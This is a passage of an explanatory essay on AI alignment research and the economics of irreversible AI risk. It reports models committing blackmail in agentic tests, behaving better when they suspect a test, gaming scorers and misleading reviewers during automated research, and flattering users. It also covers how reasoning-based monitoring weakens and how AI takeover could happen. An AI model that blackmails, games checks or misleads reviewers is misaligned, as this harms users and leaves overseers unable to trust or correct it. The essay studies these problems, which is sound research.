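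Another set of examples was quite different from the tests. In each one, a person facing a dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer but did not have to act itself. This set worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the tests, with one twenty-eighth of the data.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training data | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
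| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice had to be good for the training to work. In the last step of preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

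The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, while training on near-copies raised the test scores but did little to improve the model elsewhere. Anthropic had seen the same thing in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on near-copies. That model almost never committed blackmail in the tests, so a developer who looked only at those results would have thought the problem was solved. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained that way.

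Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation and shows that a model's good behaviour can be narrow.

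The researchers therefore tried to change the background by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them written to resemble the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also aimed at making the model harmless. Rewarding the model for finishing difficult tasks would have been a harder test, since it might teach the model to cut corners.

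### When training doesn't carry over

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic and studies what happens inside models (interpretability), gave a gloomier summary. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

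Both accounts can be true. Lindsey described what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and highlighted the ones that worked. Several of their attempts would support his summary. But on a critical try, people would need to know beforehand which methods will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents worked better than conversations, so they can't reliably predict how the method will behave in a new setting.

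OpenAI's results with documents were much less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AIs. The model became less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference on more realistic tests. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so these results don't refute Anthropic's finding, but they suggest that the benefit depends on details nobody has identified.

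*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), reports that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. A company that reuses a successful alignment method on a new model may therefore get a different result if earlier training has changed.

A method can also appear to carry over when it hasn't, because the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Lindsey's team located and weakened the activity inside the model associated with suspecting a test, the rate rose to 8%.

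That correction is useful, but it works only as far as researchers can find the suspicion inside the model. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled ways to measure whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

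### From a weaker model to a stronger one

People will eventually have to supervise AI systems cleverer than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by letting a weak model teach a stronger one:

1. The weak model answers a set of questions and gets some of them wrong.
2. The strong model trains on those answers, without seeing the correct ones.
3. Researchers compare its score with that of a copy trained on correct answers.

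They measure success as the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct answers scores 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described using a teacher with half a billion weights to train a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

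The agents' methods carried over unevenly. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They made only one attempt and suspect they applied the method badly. Still, this test involved the study's biggest jump in model strength, and the method showed no clear benefit.

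The set-up was also easier than the real problem would be. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a program that checked them against the correct ones, so they could see which methods worked. Nobody will have such a program for questions that no human can answer. Nothing suggests, either, that the student model was trying to mislead its teacher, as a misaligned superhuman system might.

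Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went on to test safety methods directly on larger models in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The best method for each failure closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, and all ten methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied these methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

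These are probably the best published results on whether a method still works on larger models. But the largest model in that comparison had 14 billion weights, and Amazon's Ergo has nearly 80 times as many. All the models were also far too weak to be dangerous. When the agents optimised for a single test instead of several, their methods didn't generalise, much as near-copies had failed in Anthropic's earlier work.

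Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full training, stands at 72%.

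However, the two models were nearly equal in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The early Opus had already had some alignment training, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment is good evidence that one generation of AI can help align the next when the step is small. Christiano's view that developers can proceed by small steps depends on this, but it also depends on the method continuing to work over many steps.

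At least one safety method is already getting weaker as models improve. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which might make up for the loss.

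### Good behaviour by a system that couldn't do much harm

Anthropic said in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Its previous report had called the risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

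The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but required no redactions.

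The reviewers' main reason for reassurance won't last. If a model is safe because it can't carry out a catastrophe, each improvement in its abilities makes it less safe unless something else improves too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. After a year of progress in alignment, METR still had no better reason to be confident.

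A clean record by such a model is also weak evidence about its aims. Suppose people think it equally likely that a system has safe aims and that it would seize power if it could. With safe aims, it has a 99% chance of behaving well in a long series of ordinary tasks. With dangerous aims, its chance might still be 90%, because people could catch and retrain it if it misbehaved. Seeing it behave well should raise confidence in its aims from 50% to only 52%. If it had behaved equally well when it could have seized power, and a dangerous system would have held back only 10% of the time, confidence should rise to 91%. But nobody can safely run that test, because it requires situations where going rogue could really succeed, which Carlsmith (2025) calls "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

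Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the supporting claim that experience with the company's earlier, weaker models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in its new ones. This inference is reasonable as long as each model resembles the last, but the report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current models pretty well aligned. He would probably even prefer the considered values of his favourite, Claude 3 Opus, to those of a typical person. But he is still very worried about alignment in later systems.

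Bad behaviour by weak systems is more informative than good behaviour. A model that breaks into a company during a test and doesn't try to hide it, as in the 2026 incidents Anthropic disclosed, is evidently not waiting for a better opportunity. This is some evidence that current training produces reckless systems more often than scheming ones, but it is weaker evidence that the same will be true of much stronger systems, which would be better at hiding what they did.

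### Letting AI do the later safety work

People may not have to solve alignment for superhuman AI themselves. They could align a system about as good at research as they are, have it align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study are an early version of this. The researchers compared them with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven failures the people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a person cost $150. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't improve their results.

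The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they tested about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, while the people couldn't test or revise theirs. So Chen and colleagues take it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

Choosing what to measure is harder. The agents need a score to optimize, and some of the most dangerous failures may have no test because they are rare or because no model has shown them yet. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in this study. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. They also cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research is most dangerous where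 people must judge the results themselves and could miss errors.

People already have trouble judging the results. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some of the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The agents also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. In the later study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent only reran a method in the hope of a better score, but in eight it tried to mislead its reviewer.

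Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar problems in everyday use. AI systems sometimes write reports that falsely convince an AI reviewer that they have done something, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Christiano's hope that AI will speed up alignment research rests partly on the assumption that checking an idea is easier than coming up with one. That is probably still true, but checking a misleading account of an experiment can take nearly as much work as repeating the experiment.

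Byrnes's more basic objection is that an AI able to solve alignment for superhuman systems could already build such a system, so the danger would already be present by the time the AI was capable enough to help prevent it. This fits his view that a brain-like AI would become superhuman soon after its first impressive results.

Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to all safety work. Claude Opus 4.8, which is not superhuman, found methods that reduced all ten failures in small models. AI can evidently do useful work on well-defined problems long before it can build a superintelligence. The objection is much stronger for problems where nobody can yet say what a good solution would look like, because solving those may take the same broad scientific ability as inventing a new kind of AI.

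Even if one system could do both jobs, its owners could choose which to give it. A company might use it only for safety research for a year, which would help if nobody else had a similar system or if everyone who did showed the same restraint. The objection is partly about competition. If progress is gradual, AI may be a better safety researcher than any person for years before it can overpower everyone, and people could use that time well or badly. In Byrnes's scenario, this period may last only weeks.

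### What no present experiment can test

Nobody can observe how a safety method works on an AI that could overpower humanity and knows it. Researchers can tell a weaker model that it has the opportunity to do so, but a model clever enough to use such an opportunity would also be good at noticing that the story was false. If the method appears to work in such a test, that might only be because the model recognised that the scenario was invented.

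Researchers also cannot check whether their supervision would work on a system far beyond any existing one. In the weak-to-strong experiments, they know how far the student falls short because they have the correct answers. With a system smarter than every possible checker, they would have only what it and other AIs told them.

*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, points out that even optimists about monitoring and control usually expect those methods to break down at some point, when people would no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if somebody pointed it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay suggests that the methods may all fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman. If so, combining them will give less protection than one would expect from their separate records.

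Rare failures are hard to rule out even in weak systems. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about one in a thousand, or a thousand failures in a million real uses. This assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kutasov and colleagues similarly say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their dilemmas is no guarantee for other situations.

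Researchers could still learn a good deal more by fixing a method on one generation of models, publishing a prediction, and applying the method unchanged to the next several generations, including on tests that those models don't detect. Repeated success would be encouraging, but only for systems of the same general kind.

That restriction matters most for small groups. Much of what works on Claude depends on Claude having learned from human writing, which gives it ideas about honest and dishonest characters that further training can use. Byrnes's brain-like AI would learn mainly by working things out for itself, so stories about admirable AIs might have little effect on it. A group that discovered how to build such an AI would have a powerful new system and very few safety lessons tested on anything like it.

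## What can be taken back, and what waiting is worth

A small group with a new kind of AI and few tested safety methods would probably make mistakes, and the harm would depend on how many were reversible. The group could also delay any irreversible step until it knew more. Economists have worked out when this kind of delay is worthwhile.

### From a bad update to a fixed future

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* defines reversibility more practically, as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and how far they could reverse it if they tried.

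OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was relatively easy to undo. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests had looked good, and people in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

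OpenAI could do this because the model ran on computers it controlled and it still had the old version. It couldn't take back advice that people had already acted on. Somebody also had to notice the problem first, and flattery is easy to notice. A model that gave subtly bad medical advice might run for months before anyone noticed.

A system that people have come to depend on is harder to withdraw. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to give up even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. A supplier can switch off such a system in a minute, but rebuilding the staff, skills and habits it replaced may take years.

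Nobody can recall model weights once other people have downloaded them, and safety training doesn't help much, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. How long the harm lasts depends on what the model can do. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous as programmers fix them, but software fixes don't help if a model has helped someone release a virus.

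A published method is even harder to contain, since it may fit on a few pages. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee put the remark in a book, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Controlling a scarce ingredient can thus make up for being unable to withdraw the knowledge. Controlling chips might work the same way for AI, but not if the method needs only ten of them.

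Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of ordinary molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise them. Many of the biologists who had been working towards making them described the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work before anyone had succeeded. They could stop in time because they foresaw the danger, which people who create something by accident don't.

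*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make an institution's values almost permanent. Governments and religions change over time, partly because their founders die and successors reinterpret what they wanted. With advanced AI, an institution could store a detailed record of its values in many places and use error correction to keep the copies identical. AI systems with the same values would apply them to new cases, and if one system began to drift, the others could compare it with the record and reset it. If the institution were also strong enough to put down any rebellion, it might last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

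Lock-in of this kind could happen even if alignment succeeds, because AI that reliably does what its makers intend would be very good at preserving their errors. But the argument is speculative. Holden Karnofsky made a similar one in a series of essays on why this may be the most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he identifies lock-in as a weak point and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

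Reversing any mistake takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress takes ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

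| Mistake | What people can do afterwards | Could a small group cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad model runs on its owner's computers | Restore the old version within hours or days | Yes, though it would usually have few users |
| Many people depend on a faulty system | Rebuild other ways of working over months or years | Only if its system spreads widely, as some software written by volunteers has |
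| Someone releases dangerous weights | Defend against misuse, but not recall the copies | Yes |
| Someone publishes a dangerous method | Control the materials or hardware it needs, if they are scarce | Yes, with a single post |
| A few people, or one set of values, gain lasting control | Perhaps nothing | Only if the group or its AI first became enormously powerful |

A takeover by AI is the extreme case of the last row. A small group can't easily make the worst mistakes directly, but it can easily publish, and publishing is nearly irreversible. The researchers in Byrnes's scenario routinely publish their results, so they might make their most serious mistake before they had built anything powerful, by describing the method to everyone with more chips.

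### Why an open choice has value

Two papers explain why it can be better to delay a step that nobody can undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about developing natural land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, someone who waits a year can still build, and can first take into account any new information about what the land is worth. Someone who has already built can't use that information, because they can't get the land back.

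Analysts usually compared such choices by working out the average result of each and picking the highest. Henry proved that this method leads people to take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral, caring only about the average and not how widely the results vary. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

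What they left out is called option value, or sometimes quasi-option value. It is the difference between two averages:

option value = average result of choosing after the news − best average result of choosing before it.

This is never negative, since anyone who gets the news can ignore it. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value of a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. That right is valuable because its holder can decline to use it if the price falls.

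In its guidance on weighing costs and benefits, the OECD says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. People gain nothing by waiting if they won't learn anything in the meantime. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for waiting can also fail if people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

### A worked example

Suppose that building an AI system gains 100 with a chance of 95% and loses 1,000 with a chance of 5%, and that nobody can undo the loss. Building now is worth

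0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Waiting a year lowers the gain to 90, but with probability *q* it reveals whether the system would be good or bad. If it does, people build only a good one, which is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 on average. If they learn nothing, they build anyway, which is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. Waiting is therefore worth

35.5 × (1 − *q*) + 85.5 × *q* = 35.5 + 50*q*.

This is more than 45 if *q* exceeds 0.19.

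| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Value of waiting | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | −9.5 |
| 0.19 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.9 | 80.5 | 35.5 |

The option value is 50*q* and delay loses 9.5, so the gain from waiting is 50*q* − 9.5. This gain can be negative, although the option value cannot. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct another economist who had confused the two. They describe option value as a kind of tax that a planner should add to the cost of an irreversible step. At *q* = 0.1 the tax is only 5, so building now is still better. Arrow and Fisher had said in 1974 that an irreversible action may well be worth taking.

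The same formula applies if a year of tests can never prove a system safe but has a probability *q* of exposing a fatal flaw when there is one. Only the chance of catching that flaw counts, however many others the tests find. A year of research could fix dozens of ordinary problems and still not be worth the wait if it had less than a 19% chance of exposing a system that behaves well only until it can win.

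If people could undo the mistake for a net loss of 20, the answer would change. Building now would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 94, while waiting a year could never be worth more than 85.5, even if it revealed everything. In this example, building the system and seeing what happens would then be the better choice, as societies usually do with new technology.

A much larger loss changes it in the other direction. If the bad outcome is a loss of 10,000, building now is worth −405, and nobody should do it. Waiting helps only if the tests catch at least 83% of fatal flaws, because building a system that has passed them is worth 85.5 − 500 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of fatal flaws they catch. If they catch fewer, people shouldn't build the system even when it passes.

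### When someone else may build first

The example assumes that nothing happens during the year of waiting. Now suppose that another group builds the system in the meantime with probability *r*, at the same odds, and that everyone shares the result. If it does, those who waited get 45, the same as if they had built it themselves. Their gain from waiting falls to

(1 − *r*) × (50*q* − 9.5).

At *q* = 0.5, waiting gains 15.5 with no rival and 6.2 with a 60% chance of one. Waiting is still the better choice whenever *q* exceeds 0.19, because under these assumptions a rival can reduce the gain from waiting but can't turn it into a loss.

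The value of waiting depends on how many others could build the system. If only one other project could, and it had a 2% chance of doing so in the year, waiting would keep nearly all its value. If a hundred small groups each had an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one would build it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the gain from waiting would fall to about 2. So the small-group claim, if true, weakens the case for one careful builder to wait alone. This holds even if the groups aren't reckless on average, because the most optimistic one can build the system whatever the others decide.

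Builders have a reason to hurry when they think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose the other group has a 10% chance of disaster instead of 5%, so that its system is worth −10 on average. At *q* = 0.5, waiting is then better only if the chance of being overtaken is below 22%. Each group may believe the other is less safe, and then both will rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two states racing to build general AI, observes that those who speed up justify it by claiming to be better at safety.

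A prize for coming first has a similar effect. If the winner keeps the whole gain but everyone suffers in a disaster, a rival's success is worth −50 to those who waited. They should wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 14%.

### Spreading a risky technology slowly

Societies also have choices between all and nothing, since they can use AI in some places and hold it back in others. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A planner who cares only about average results should introduce the technology in a sector when

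extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck.

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using it can't go back to the old technology, and the damage is between one and five times what the sector produces. The chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The economy grows at 2% a year with the old technology. If the new one raises that to 2.6%, it reaches every sector in about 40 years under the best plan. If it raises growth to 3.8%, that takes almost 60 years.

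Perhaps surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's power. With interest rates at 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8% a year adds up to seven times as much in today's money as one that grows by 2.6%. Second, benefits in the distant future count for nearly as much as benefits now, so a few years' delay at the start loses little of the total benefit.

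Faster growth is a reason to adopt later in the dangerous sectors, but sooner where the damage is smaller than the benefit. Solving the condition for each sector gives a wait of about 59 years for the most dangerous sectors if growth is fast and 43 if it is slow. For the least dangerous, the wait is about 9 years if growth is fast and 18 if it is slow.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions and aren't forecasts. If a disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of twenty, the slower-growing technology could reach every sector after about 12 years. The model also requires growth to stay below the interest rate, which rules out anything like an intelligence explosion. It also assumes that people survive the disaster.

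Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In their model, though, a planner can decide which sectors use it. The small-group claim is about people creating a system that no planner knows about, and slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop them. A slow rollout might still limit the damage, because fewer banks, power stations and laboratories would already be under AI control when a rogue system appeared.

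### When people learn only by building

The case for waiting is weaker if people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough. They thought this was unusual in environmental decisions. Biologists, for instance, can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without clearing the forest. They added that even where people must act to learn, a little action may be enough, since one test well can settle the question without a hundred more.

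Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers as time passes, however little they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn by using it, and often reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose a tool earns 1 a year but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 a year. The expected value of a year's use is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But if that year reveals whether the tool is harmful, and people can stop using it if it is, the second year is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The two years together are then worth 0.4, so people should try the tool. If they can't stop once they have started, the two years are worth −0.4, and they shouldn't try it.

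Gans compares each case with a world in which nobody can learn anything:

| How people find out about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if they expect AI to do more good than harm, but perhaps faster if they expect the reverse |
| By studying it in a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if they expect more good than harm, otherwise no change |

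The surprising entry is for people who expect more harm than good and can't go back. If they had no way to learn more, they would never use AI. But if a small amount of use could change their minds, that use may be worthwhile even though they can't undo it.

OpenAI's flattering update supports Gans's argument. Tests before release missed the problem, and ordinary use exposed it within three days. Gans expects this wherever harm depends on how people respond, as it does with schools and social media, because a laboratory can't reproduce a whole society's reaction. But his argument holds only if a warning arrives before the damage becomes too great. It fails if the first clear sign that a system is dangerous is that it has taken control, because people could no longer act on what they had learned.

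Companies often deal with this by running a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI at once, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. Waiting keeps the firm's options open, but a pilot also lets it learn about its own operations for a modest price. According to the paper, a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the possible loss is limited. The possible loss from testing a customer service program is limited, but with superhuman AI it is limited only if the system can't get out, and a group that doesn't know what it has built has no reason to make sure of that.

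People can also prepare in advance to make mistakes easier to repair. Gans suggests a public archive of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that historians could still recognise AI forgeries later. He also recommends paying for research on several designs of AI at once. A design that turns out to be dangerous will be much easier to give up if another already works. Nuclear power developed along lines that suited the military, and by the time safer designs looked attractive, switching to them was expensive.

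### The price of delay

In the worked example, a year's delay costs a tenth of the gain. Nick Bostrom argues that the real cost could be very high for people alive today, because superintelligence might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's low risk of dying. Building superintelligence then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

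1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. That calculation treats the thousandth year of life as being as valuable as the next one, and it ignores how the gains are shared. In his later models, which correct for some of this, a high risk is still often acceptable. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the interests of future generations and other important factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

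The 97% figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The case for caution is much stronger when the choice is whether to wait another year. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of more than 8 billion. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean only as many expected deaths as a 0.7-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept the delay if it lowers that risk by more than 0.7 points. The first year or two of safety research might well do that, but later years probably would not, because the easier problems would already have been solved. Anyone who also counts future generations should be willing to wait much longer.

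The people deciding may not count lives this way. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, someone with ten years left to live would accept a risk of more than 99%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should take bigger risks. It adds that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, because a technique that halves a system's risk could persuade someone to build it who would otherwise have held back.

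Delay can also close options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some tasks, such as agreements to share power, will be feasible only before AI progress speeds up, because afterwards one side may be too far ahead to need an agreement. The reasons for putting off an irreversible step are therefore often reasons to start other work at once. This usually includes safety research, which may be useless if it starts too late but wastes only some money and a few careers if it turns out to be unnecessary.

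A developer willing to pause must still decide when. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer with a 12-month lead who spends all of it on a pause and moves research computing to safety, so that safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If safety research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons never go out of date, the developer should pause at the start, because the knowledge then protects every later model. A later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons would have gone out of date, and even then the extra protection must outweigh the risks people run before the pause starts. Both conditions partly hold today. Claude agents already find alignment methods faster than people do, and some lessons from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones.

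Bostrom also prefers a late pause. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is capable, then stop briefly before putting it to full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That could suit a large company with a year's lead and a good idea of what its models can do, but it would be a poor plan for a group whose system could become superhuman within a single training run, because the group might not know this had happened until it was too late to stop.

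## Which rules would reach a small group

Others could stop a group that doesn't know when to stop, but only if a rule covers what the group is doing and officials can see it. Most AI rules, whether in force or proposed, fail at least one of these conditions for a group with only a few people and a few chips.

### If mass destruction became easy

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

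Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. Szilard couldn't have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. In Bostrom's optimistic version, states might have banned glass and seized batteries, using informers and police raids, after a few cities had been destroyed.

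Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means at least 15% of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, or reliably solve global problems together. A few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

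The more harm one use of a technology can do, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend the year making a disease that kills billions, a single success would be enough to threaten civilisation. Bostrom also considers technologies with a hidden danger, which people would adopt believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

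The threat of punishment would do almost nothing to stop a small group from creating superhuman AI by accident. Such AI would be easy to make, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use an easy weapon whatever the punishment. An accident could come from anyone who experimented with the method, and punishment would deter few of them because they wouldn't expect to do any harm.

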